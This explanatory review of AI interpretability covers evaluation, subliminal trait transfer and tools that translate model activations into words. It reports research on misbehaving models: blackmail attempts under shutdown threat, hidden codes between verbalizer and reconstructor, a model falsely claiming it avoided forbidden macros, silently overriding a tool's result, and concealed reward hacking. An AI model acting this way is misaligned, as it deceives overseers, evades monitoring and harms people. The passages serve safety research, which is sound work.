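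Perez and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline is one situated human reading, not a universal one. They also note that a concept counts as either present or absent, so a summary that mentions pay in passing gets the same credit as one that makes pay its main theme.

### Texts with several valid readings

One agreed reading may be enough for a survey summary but not for a poem. If a poem's readers disagreed, two-way entailment would record the disagreement as if one of them had to be wrong. Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational hermeneutics*, think evaluations of generative AI should allow for such cases. Hermeneutics, the tradition to which Dilthey belonged, is the theory of interpretation. One of its main ideas is the hermeneutic circle, in which a reader uses a line of a poem to form a view of the whole, then uses that view to reread the line, and continues until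 the two fit.

They describe three challenges in evaluating a model's cultural output. Meaning depends on context, so a reader today finds a different meaning in *Huckleberry Finn* than a reader in nineteenth-century America did. Communities with different values can hold different but equally valid interpretations. Ambiguity can also be worth keeping. A search engine benefits from determining whether "light" refers to brightness or weight, but a poem may need both meanings.

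Kommers and colleagues propose changes to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. They say a benchmark should follow a conversation over several turns instead of scoring one reply, and should include people and examine what they and the model produce together. It should also measure the cultural context as well as the output, for example by recording which groups of readers find a reply appropriate and why. They cite existing work in this direction, such as a test of cultural expectations with more than 10,000 human annotations and another that compares the norms of Chinese and American viewers of AI-generated videos.

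*Computational hermeneutics* is a position paper and reports no experiments. It doesn't explain how an evaluator would tell a valid minority reading from a mistake, which is what she most needs to know before giving up the idea of a single right answer. The single-claim method could help, because two critics who disagree about a poem should still agree on what its sentences literally say, and a reading that gets the literal meaning wrong is worse in any community.

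Kommers and colleagues also suggest that models themselves interpret, and that attention is an example of the hermeneutic circle. The comparison is loose, because attention in most chatbots uses only the earlier text. The end of a poem therefore never changes the vectors for its first line, whereas a person who finishes the poem can go back and read that line differently.

### Number lists that pass on a preference

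In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that models can pick up a trait from text in which no reader can find any sign of it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Readers therefore can't point to words in the text as evidence of the trait, the way critics can when they disagree about a poem.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains more than numbers and separators. They train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, on the rest without telling it about the animal, then ask for its favourite animal. According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, students of a GPT-4.1 teacher told that it loved owls chose owls more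 than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for students of a neutral teacher. Worse traits can spread in the same way. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, one student recommended murdering him.

Cloud and colleagues had other language models examine the numbers, and none identified the trait. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether the signal depends on learned associations. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the signal depended on such associations, noise should have weakened it, but the shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. They conclude that accidental connections in the weights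 play a key role, though they don't claim to have shown that these are the whole explanation.

If the connections are accidental, the student must share them for the trait to transfer. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student towards the teacher if both started from the same weights. They found no transfer between models with different initial weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer between two model families. Qwen students trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favoured cats chose cats 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent for the original Qwen. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), skill at counting letters passed through a teacher's ordinary text answers to a student built on the same model, but not to one built on a different model.

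More recent work shows that shared initial weights help greatly but are not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia models whose initial weights and training data order they could vary separately. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When both the initial weights and the data order differed, 19 per cent of students beat every control, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

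Tang and colleagues also found that some of the signal is simply how often each number appears. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only these frequencies, the Pythia students still showed 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect, and the OLMo students 5 to 36 per cent. Someone who tallied the numbers might therefore notice that the teacher's lists were unusual, but could not learn from the tally that the difference had anything to do with an animal.

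The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when training could change all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model sees before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the prompt from its training and in 12.9 per cent with no prompt. However, subliminal learning now seems to be more than an artefact of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, agree that it is usually absent when all the weights can change, but found that other constraints on training can produce it. Tang and colleagues produced it in a Pythia model without LoRA.

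In these experiments, the information a text carries is clearly separate from what the text means. You may be able to tell from a person's accent where she grew up, even if she is only reading out a museum's opening hours. Similarly, the teacher's numbers carry information about its trait, in the sense that they would have been slightly different without the trait. But they don't mean that owls are lovable, and a reader can't derive any claim from them to agree with or deny. Unlike the information in an accent, the information in the numbers is of little use to anyone except a model much like the teacher.

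It isn't even clear which attitude the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in the animal experiments liked the animal, so the experiments can't show whether the student picked up the liking or only the concept. A student that had only become more likely to mention owls would also name them as its favourite.

In a further experiment without a teacher, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on lists of uniformly random numbers that no model had written. Their preliminary research note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, describes how they estimated which numbers would push a model towards or away from naming elephants as its favourite animal, then skipped some of those that would push it away during training. The model's stated favourite changed. The most effective numbers differed between models, even those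 built by the same recipe from different random starts. If 64 pushes one model away from elephants but has no such effect on another, its effect depends on the models' weights, and 64 is not a word for anything in either model.

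## Translating internal activations into words

In the café example, nobody could tell from the summary alone whether the model had detected that visitors complained about the queue more often than the prices. Reading its activations might provide evidence that it had, because they represent much that the answer leaves out. In one experiment, researchers told a Claude model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. The copied sentence didn't mention fruit, but one of the tools described below found "orange" in the activations.

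An activation is hard to put into words because its numbers, often several thousand of them, have no labels. Any words for it have to come from somewhere else. With the older tools, a researcher does most of the interpreting and supplies the words herself, while the newer ones produce words she can read directly.

### Probes, features and graphs

With a linear probe, the researcher chooses the words in advance. To build one for the café, she would give the model many sets of comments, some mainly about the queue and some mainly about the prices, and record an activation for each. She would label the activations and fit a formula to them:

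p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ converts any total into a value between 0 and 1. If the total for a new activation is 2, the probe gives a probability of about 0.88 that the queue is the main complaint.

Even if the model represented the toilets as the main complaint, this probe would choose between the queue and the prices. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the Hugging Face website, also points out that a probe shows that someone can decode the information, but not necessarily that the model uses it. On the other hand, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) presume in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that a calculation as simple as a probe is less able to report things that aren't in the activation.

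A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a question. It learns a large dictionary of directions, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is the strength of that feature in this activation. Training favours rebuilding the activation accurately from few features, so nearly all the strengths are zero. For example, feature 20,417 might have a strength of 6 and feature 311 a strength of 2. To find out what feature 20,417 represents, a researcher or another model reads the passages that activate it most strongly. If they are all about queues at airports, the feature might represent queues, crowds or travel, and the researcher or model has to decide which.

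The dictionary can also have gaps that are hard to predict, and a list of active features still doesn't show how they fit together.

An attribution graph adds some of the missing connections by estimating, for one prompt and one output, how strongly each active feature affected later features and the output. In the Dallas experiment, a path runs from Dallas to Texas to "Austin". If features are missing or doubtfully named, the graph has the same faults. It also explains only one output, not everything the model represents at that point. Anthropic helped to develop both tools, but its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that trained researchers still have to interpret the tools' results carefully.

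### Asking about an activation in words

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. A researcher puts the activation into the oracle's input, where the vector for a word would normally go, and adds a question such as "What is the main complaint?" The oracle replies in ordinary sentences.

Training an oracle requires activations whose content is already known. Researchers often take these from conversations in which an instruction determines what the oracle should answer. For example, if the instruction told an assistant to discuss quantum mechanics, the oracle should identify quantum mechanics as the assistant's topic. Karvonen and colleagues, who named these models, found that oracles perform better when first trained on a more general task, such as reproducing the text that led up to an activation.

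Researchers can train an oracle only on questions with known answers, which limits what it can reliably express. They most want to use it where nobody knows the answer, such as whether a model has a suspicion it hasn't mentioned. The oracle may also base its answer on the question instead of using the activations. If a researcher asks, "Did the model notice the queue?", the oracle could say yes simply because people often complain about queues in cafés.

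Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10 per cent in either direction. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The team used one narrow set of questions and a minimal training recipe, so more careful training might reduce both problems, but it could not remove the hint that the question gives the oracle.

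### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Anthropic's researchers introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in sentences without needing a question. The method uses three copies of a language model. The first stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second, the activation verbalizer, describes an activation in text. The third, the activation reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the activation.

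The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with instructions to describe a vector, with the activation in place of one token. It writes four or five short passages, usually totaling no more than about 500 tokens. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that supplied the activation, which for the Claude models was about two-thirds of the way through the network. It reads the description, and a final step converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. The researchers scale all activations to the same length before comparing them.

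Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023, and Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time as Anthropic.

An unmodified copy of the model produces nonsense when used as a verbalizer, because it has never seen an activation from a later layer in the place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut passages off at random points, record the original model's activation at the last token of each, and ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to summarise each passage. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.

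Opus 4.5 writes these summaries from the text alone, without seeing the activations. Its instructions are to describe the four or five features that would be most important to a language model for predicting what comes next. The verbalizer therefore first learns one model's guesses about what another is likely to represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. The summaries are written as short paragraphs under topic headings, a style the verbalizer keeps throughout its later training.

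After the warm start, the two copies train together to reduce the reconstruction loss:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the verbalizer's description, and AR(z) is the activation the reconstructor builds from z. The double bars measure the distance between the two activations. The average covers many activations and the descriptions the verbalizer samples for them.

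The reconstructor learns in the usual way, by adjusting its weights to bring its guess closer to the original activation. The verbalizer needs a different method because it chooses separate words, and those choices can't be adjusted smoothly. It is trained with reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when the reconstruction error is smaller. Suppose it writes three descriptions of one activation from the café comments. "Complaints about waiting" leads to an error of 0.12, "general customer feedback" to 0.16, and "complaints about prices" to 0.20. Training then makes the first description more likely and the last less likely. The versions for openly available models are trained by comparing a group of descriptions in this way.

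Training also includes a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Such a penalty normally discourages a model from moving too far from the word probabilities it started with. After the warm start, the verbalizer writes readable summaries, so the penalty helps keep them readable by reducing the reward if the verbalizer drifts into strings of symbols.

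### What the reconstruction score measures

Researchers report an NLA's success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE). This compares its error with the error from guessing the average activation every time:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ baseline error)

If the baseline error is 0.50 and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and guessing the average would score 0. Anthropic's NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after the full training. With the same baseline, the error would fall from 0.30–0.35 to 0.10–0.20.

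An FVE of 0.70 means that the reconstructions explain 70 per cent of the variance in the activations, not that 70 per cent of the description is true. The loss measures only how accurately the activation is reconstructed, so the description doesn't have to be true, or even readable. Two spies could agree that "the weather is fine in Lisbon" means that a parcel has arrived. The message would work even if it were raining there, but anyone who read it literally would be misled. A verbalizer and a reconstructor could develop a similar code, because both change during training.

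This happened in some early experiments without the warm start, where the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a hidden code in their finished NLAs. When they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly relying on what the words ordinarily mean. This is good evidence that the descriptions are in ordinary language, but it doesn't show that they are true of the model, and some contain false claims.

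A high-scoring description can also omit the detail that matters to the interpreter. Suppose two activations are almost identical, except that one represents the queue as the main complaint and the other the prices. If that difference accounts for 2 per cent of the variance, a description that omits it can still score well.

Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it could also infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Given an activation about a café, it might mention a queue because cafés often have them. Unlike with a probe, nobody can trace a phrase in the description to a particular part of the activation. The verbalizer may also be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model might react to a hidden trigger without being able to describe it.

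NLAs also take a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors and raised its FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens about each activation, so running it on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical.

### Reading what a model is poised to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It takes its words from the model's own vocabulary and looks for states that would make the model more likely to say a certain word, immediately or later.

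The method improves on an older one called the logit lens. Normally, only the last layer's activation goes through the decoder, the weights that score each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens puts an earlier activation through the decoder instead, as if the remaining layers would change nothing. This works quite well near the end of the network but badly earlier on, where the layers encode information differently.

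The Jacobian lens corrects for these changes. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each number in one list would change if each number in another list changed slightly. Here it connects an activation at an earlier layer to activations at the final layer. The researchers computed the tables for a thousand prompts and averaged them:

Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for all t′ ≥ t

The letter l is the earlier layer, t is the position of the token at that layer, and t′ is the same position or a later one. Including later positions is what allows the lens to find words that the model is not about to say next. Averaging over many prompts removes effects that depend on one particular context. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this average table and put the result through the decoder:

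lens(hₗ) = softmax(W norm(Jₗhₗ))

W is the decoder, "norm" is a rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words with the highest probabilities form the reading.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the decoder uses the first as the score for "price" and the second as the score for "queue". An activation from an earlier layer is (3, 1). If we ignore the rescaling step, the logit lens gives "price" a probability of about 0.88. But suppose the remaining layers usually swap the two numbers. The Jacobian lens accounts for this by turning (3, 1) into (1, 3), so it gives "queue" the probability of about 0.88 instead.

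*J-Space* compares the lenses on a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 of 34, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens's list only after layer 26. The prompt doesn't contain the word, so the reading shows something the model inferred.

### Words without a sentence

The Jacobian lens provides words but not propositions. In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, "fake" appeared in three different situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was reading emails in an invented scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 was reading forged search results, and Claude Opus 4.6 was about to make up a software bug and report it as real. A reader who had only the word could not tell whether the model represented the situation, the evidence, or its own next action as fake. The researchers used the transcripts to determine which.

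Several words can also represent a single idea. After a model had read only the word "shark" in a list, the lens found "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". This doesn't show that the model was considering submarines. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache note that about 25 of the lens's words can be active at once, but suggest that together they may be closer to one state of mind than to 25 separate thoughts.

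A word's absence from the lens's readings is also weak evidence that the model isn't using the information. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a fixed length and asked it to continue them. It broke its lines in about the right places, which requires keeping track of the number of characters, but no numbers appeared in the readings. When they asked it how long a line was, numbers appeared. The model had been using the character count while continuing the passages, but in a form that the lens could not read.

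The lens can also find only concepts that have their own token. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports that in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" tended to appear when the model read ambiguous sentences such as puns and crossword clues. Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar states that the lens cannot find, because English has no single token for the phrase. He describes this work, which he did with two junior researchers, as preliminary.

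### Swapping one word for another

The words in a reading might only be a by-product of the model's work. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues changed the activations and observed what the model did. Each word in the vocabulary has an associated direction. To replace "spider" with "ant", they measured how much of each word's direction an activation contained and swapped the two amounts. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would then have 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The rest of the activation stayed the same.

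| Task | Swap | Result in the example | Result over many trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the sport you are thinking of | Soccer to rugby | "Soccer" became "Rugby" | The new item reached the top five answers in 88% of trials, over several categories |
| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | Spider to ant | "8" became "6" | The answer changed as predicted on 54% of similar questions for Haiku 4.5, and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
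| Give the capital, language or continent of France | France to China | "Paris" became "Beijing", and so on | 76 of 192 trials succeeded, or 101 at double strength, including tests on months, animals and numbers |
| Name the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish to French | "Spanish" became "French" | The answer changed on nearly every trial |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish to French | The model went on in Spanish | The swap had almost no effect |

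In the spider experiment, swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping "8" for "6". This suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the number of legs. If the animal swap had changed the answer directly, because the direction for "spider" contained a little of the direction for "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

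For the Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared in the readings for both tasks in the table, but it affected the answer only when the model had to name the language. When the model continued the passage, it must have relied on some other representation of the language. A word in a reading can therefore show what the model represents without explaining its output.

Another experiment compared the part of a representation that the lens can read with the rest. For a typical concept, the readable part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. Yet swapping this part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5 per cent. An FVE of 0.70 could therefore be misleading, because a description with that score could still leave out a small part of the variance that can have most of the influence on what a model reports.

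### How far the swaps support the readings

Nanda finds the evidence from multi-step questions persuasive, and thinks that models store intermediate results in a form that many parts of the network can use. He repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B and considers the main claims confirmed, though his detailed results are more mixed. In the test of naming a chosen item, swaps had a weak effect in the expected direction, and a test across languages succeeded. The tests on rhyme and arithmetic failed, possibly because of a mistake or because Qwen is a weaker model.

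On questions like the one about the spider, swapping the final answer in Qwen always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda thinks his questions were too easy and used pairs, such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. Until someone repeats this test with harder questions, the best evidence that the lens finds real steps in a model's reasoning comes from Anthropic's work on its own models.

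Nanda is more doubtful about experiments that let a model write freely after its activations are changed. In one, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and reads that an executive, who is having an affair, plans to shut it down. While the model was reading, the lens produced words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs with its activations unchanged, and in 13 of 180 after Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these and similar words. The share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent.

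This could mean that the model behaved better because it recognised a test. But Nanda points out that removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake". Difficulty writing down its suspicion may be enough to change how the model reasons. He still thinks the experiment probably suggests the right conclusion, since the original model didn't attempt blackmail even in runs where it never mentioned a test. A useful comparison would be to prevent the model from writing words such as "fake" without changing its activations. If blackmail became equally common, the experiment would provide little evidence of unstated suspicion.

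Nanda expects the lens to produce many false alarms and to be better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. Gurnee and colleagues also compare their findings with a theory of consciousness in the brain, but Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) acknowledges that the results don't show whether Claude is conscious.

### Choosing a tool

A researcher who already has a specific question should usually start with a probe, if she can collect examples with known answers. To find out whether the activations contain information about the queue, she could write comments in which she controls the main complaint. She should then test the probe on comments with a different style and length, in case it detects long comments rather than queues. If she can't collect examples, she could use an oracle, but she should word the question in several ways and include some misleading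 versions. If the oracle answers yes when asked whether the main complaint was the queue, and yes again when asked whether it was the toilets, it is responding to the question rather than the activation.

If she doesn't know what to ask, she needs a tool that can show her something she didn't think to look for. The Jacobian lens is a good place to start because it takes little compute. Nanda built his version from 25 short prompts, and once someone has built a lens, she can apply it to every token in a long transcript. An NLA is more useful for a few places where something seems odd, since it can describe how concepts are related. If both suggest that the model ignored the comments and relied on what people usually say about museum cafés, that is more convincing than either result alone. However, Nanda thinks both methods rely on the way the model represents words, so the two results are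 not fully independent.

She has to change a state before she can claim that it caused an output. An attribution graph or a reading from the lens can help her choose which state to change. For the café, she might write down what she expects to happen, then swap the model's representations of "queue" and "price" while it reads the comments. If the summary changes from "expensive" to "slow", that supports the claim that the model used its representation of the main complaint. If the summary doesn't change, the model may still have represented the queue, just as it represented Spanish while continuing the passage, but she would have no evidence that this representation produced the summary.

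## Testing whether a translated activation is true of the model

Suppose the researcher in the café example runs a natural language autoencoder (NLA) while the model reads the visitors' comments, and the verbalizer writes, "Most visitors complained about the queue, and the model is choosing to blame the prices instead." The verbalizer is also a language model, so she has to interpret its sentence as carefully as the summary she started with. She can count the comments to check whether most visitors complained about the queue, but the comments can't confirm that the model is choosing to blame the prices.

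A high reconstruction score doesn't confirm that a description is true either, because the description can identify an activation without describing it correctly. In Šekrst and Geld's example, a description lists apologetic words that activate a state, then claims that the model uses the state to break unwelcome news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list. Changing the claim to "the model is estimating the reader's social class" would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed activation.

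*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on a released NLA for a Qwen model, using the reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. When the rival described a different conversation, the reconstructor picked the correct description in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was the same description with one claim made false, it picked the original only 60 per cent of the time, which is compatible with guessing. The test covered 35 conversations and counted the verbalizer's own description as the true one. If some of the original claims were already false, the reconstructor would not be expected to favour them, so its real accuracy could be somewhat better, but researchers clearly still need other tests.

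### Checking claims about the input

A researcher can start by checking claims about the text the model was reading, because she has the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary passages, then had a smaller model pick out the checkable claims and judge them. Claims about a passage's theme, such as that it concerned the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, were judged true more often than claims about details, such as quotations. The false claims were usually still related to the passage's subject. For example, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the Korean name of the dynasty's official annals, although the passage didn't contain that title.

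The researchers also described the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. If "complaints about waiting" appears at eight tokens in the café comments and "a rude waiter" at one, the researcher should trust the first more. But the same verbalizer writes all ten descriptions, so a mistake it tends to make could also recur.

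The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. This difference should have made training favour true claims, but it was noisy.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs for three open models and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released, and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in their descriptions. For example, one source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description from a Qwen model's NLA gave three different wrong names.

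Lek and colleagues present these percentages as a measure of how well the source text supports an NLA's descriptions, not of how accurately they describe the model's computation. A claim can lack support in the text but still be true of the model. For example, a model that has read only the first line of a couplet may already be planning to end the second with "rabbit". A description that mentions a rabbit would then be correct about the plan, even though nothing in the text supports it. The descriptions are also informative despite these percentages, since a reader model that saw nothing else could pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

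A verbalizer can be trained directly for accuracy. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing rewarded verifiably true claims and penalized verifiably false ones during a short final stage of training, which made checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, presumably because vague descriptions are less likely to be wrong. The reward also covers only what a judge can check against the text, so nobody knows whether a verbalizer that has learned to be accurate about the comments is also more accurate about why the model blamed the prices.

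### Whether the words carry their ordinary meaning

Paraphrasing an NLA's descriptions, translating them into French, or shuffling their bullet points lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, and the drops didn't grow during training. If the verbalizer had been hiding information in its exact words or their order, these edits should have destroyed it.

Two other rewrites, shortening the description to two or three sentences and removing its contradictions, lowered the score substantially. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reasonably reply that both remove information. But the second result is still a little uncomfortable, because the reconstructor seems to do better when it has two contradictory claims, at least one of which must be false.

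In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested a released NLA for a Qwen model by changing one claim at a time to a false alternative and measuring the damage to the reconstruction. The change made a clear difference for only about 2 per cent of the 1,517 specific claims, though the true share is probably higher because the test isn't very sensitive. Paraphrasing did little harm here as well, while masking the content words ruined the reconstruction. This suggests that the reconstructor relies on the gist of a description, which would also explain why Denamganaï's single false claims were so hard to detect.

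Dingeto also trained small NLAs on invented stories and marketplaces, where every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the two halves of the NLA developed a private code, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. A paraphrase test can miss a code that depends on the meaning of a sentence instead of its wording. In the earlier example of the spies, "the weather is fine in Lisbon" meant that a parcel had arrived, and the message might still get through if someone paraphrased it as "it's sunny in Lisbon".

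A better test is to give the descriptions to a second reconstructor, trained separately from the first, that has not learned the code. Dingeto did this with toy systems. For the facts that carried codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from between 53 and 89 per cent to between 8 and 23 per cent, while true claims kept their effect. There is no comparable evidence of codes in the large NLAs, but the test would be worth running on them.

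### Editing the description to steer the model

If a description is right about a state, changing the description should show how to change the state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," to which it normally added a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference to steer the model:

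h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

Here h is the model's activation at the line break, h′ is the altered activation, and α sets the strength of the change. Using the difference between two reconstructions cancels out any error they share.

When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked about half the time. Some of the other results were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", so the edit didn't reliably give the model a complete new plan. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it did work in Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The weak result in Opus may therefore be due more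 to the choice of layer than to a mistake in the description.

The edited description in this experiment contained the word "mouse", so steering may simply have made the model more likely to write that word, whether or not it had a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers replaced the reward for even numbers in the descriptions with a penalty, and steered the model at a single token, the closing bracket of the code. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

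Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief that came before the choice of number. Šekrst and Geld think the model may instead have responded as it would to a prompt that penalised even numbers. The state could then be a record of the instructions, or just a tendency towards certain answers. One could test this by steering the model in the same way and asking it which numbers earn a reward. A belief about the reward should affect that answer, but a mere tendency to write odd numbers shouldn't.

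The reward result is also fragile. Small details of the prompt changed the model's baseline rate of choosing even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public service. The result is good evidence that a description can identify a state that affects the output, but only in one artificial situation.

### Evidence from outside the tool

The most convincing confirmations came from evidence the NLA had no part in producing. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one conversation it replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply. These references began before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They found the same pattern in conversations where the model switched to Chinese, Korean,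 Arabic or Spanish.

The model seemed to treat these users as if their real language was not English, so the researchers suspected that its training data included prompts translated into English but paired with replies in the original language. They searched the data and found examples. This was a real test of the idea because the search could easily have found nothing. A better test would be to remove those examples, retrain the model, and see whether it still replied in other languages.

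In another case, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had already worked out 491 and was using that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than a feature for the tool's 92 did.

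The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. The timing makes their reading plausible, but the graph is evidence only for where the 491 came from, so the NLA is still the only evidence for the claim about deception.

Claims about motives are often hard to check. In a training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (short commands that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and added a line to its program saying that it hadn't. The NLA described this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. That may well be right, but a reader could have guessed it from the program alone, and the description doesn't help rule out a more innocent explanation. Šekrst and Geld point out that outside checks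 are easiest to find for ordinary behaviour and hardest for hidden aims, which people most want the tool to reveal.

Researchers can get around this by training an aim into the model themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it did so. An AI agent then tried to work out why the model did odd things, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents without one. Most attempts still failed, and success also depended on choosing the right layer. Translations from an NLA for a later layer included the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

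### What the activation adds to the transcript

A description can be true without telling the researcher anything new about the model. The verbalizer might recover the input text from the activation and then answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two tools that predate NLAs with questions such as what currency a country uses. The better tool averaged 64 per cent on a Llama model's activations, and the same Llama model also scored 64 per cent when given only the text. When the tool was applied to another model, Ministral, it scored 61 per cent, while the text alone was enough for 68. In a further experiment, the verbalizer and the model it was describing had different knowledge, and the tools' answers often reflected the verbalizer's knowledge instead of the other model's.

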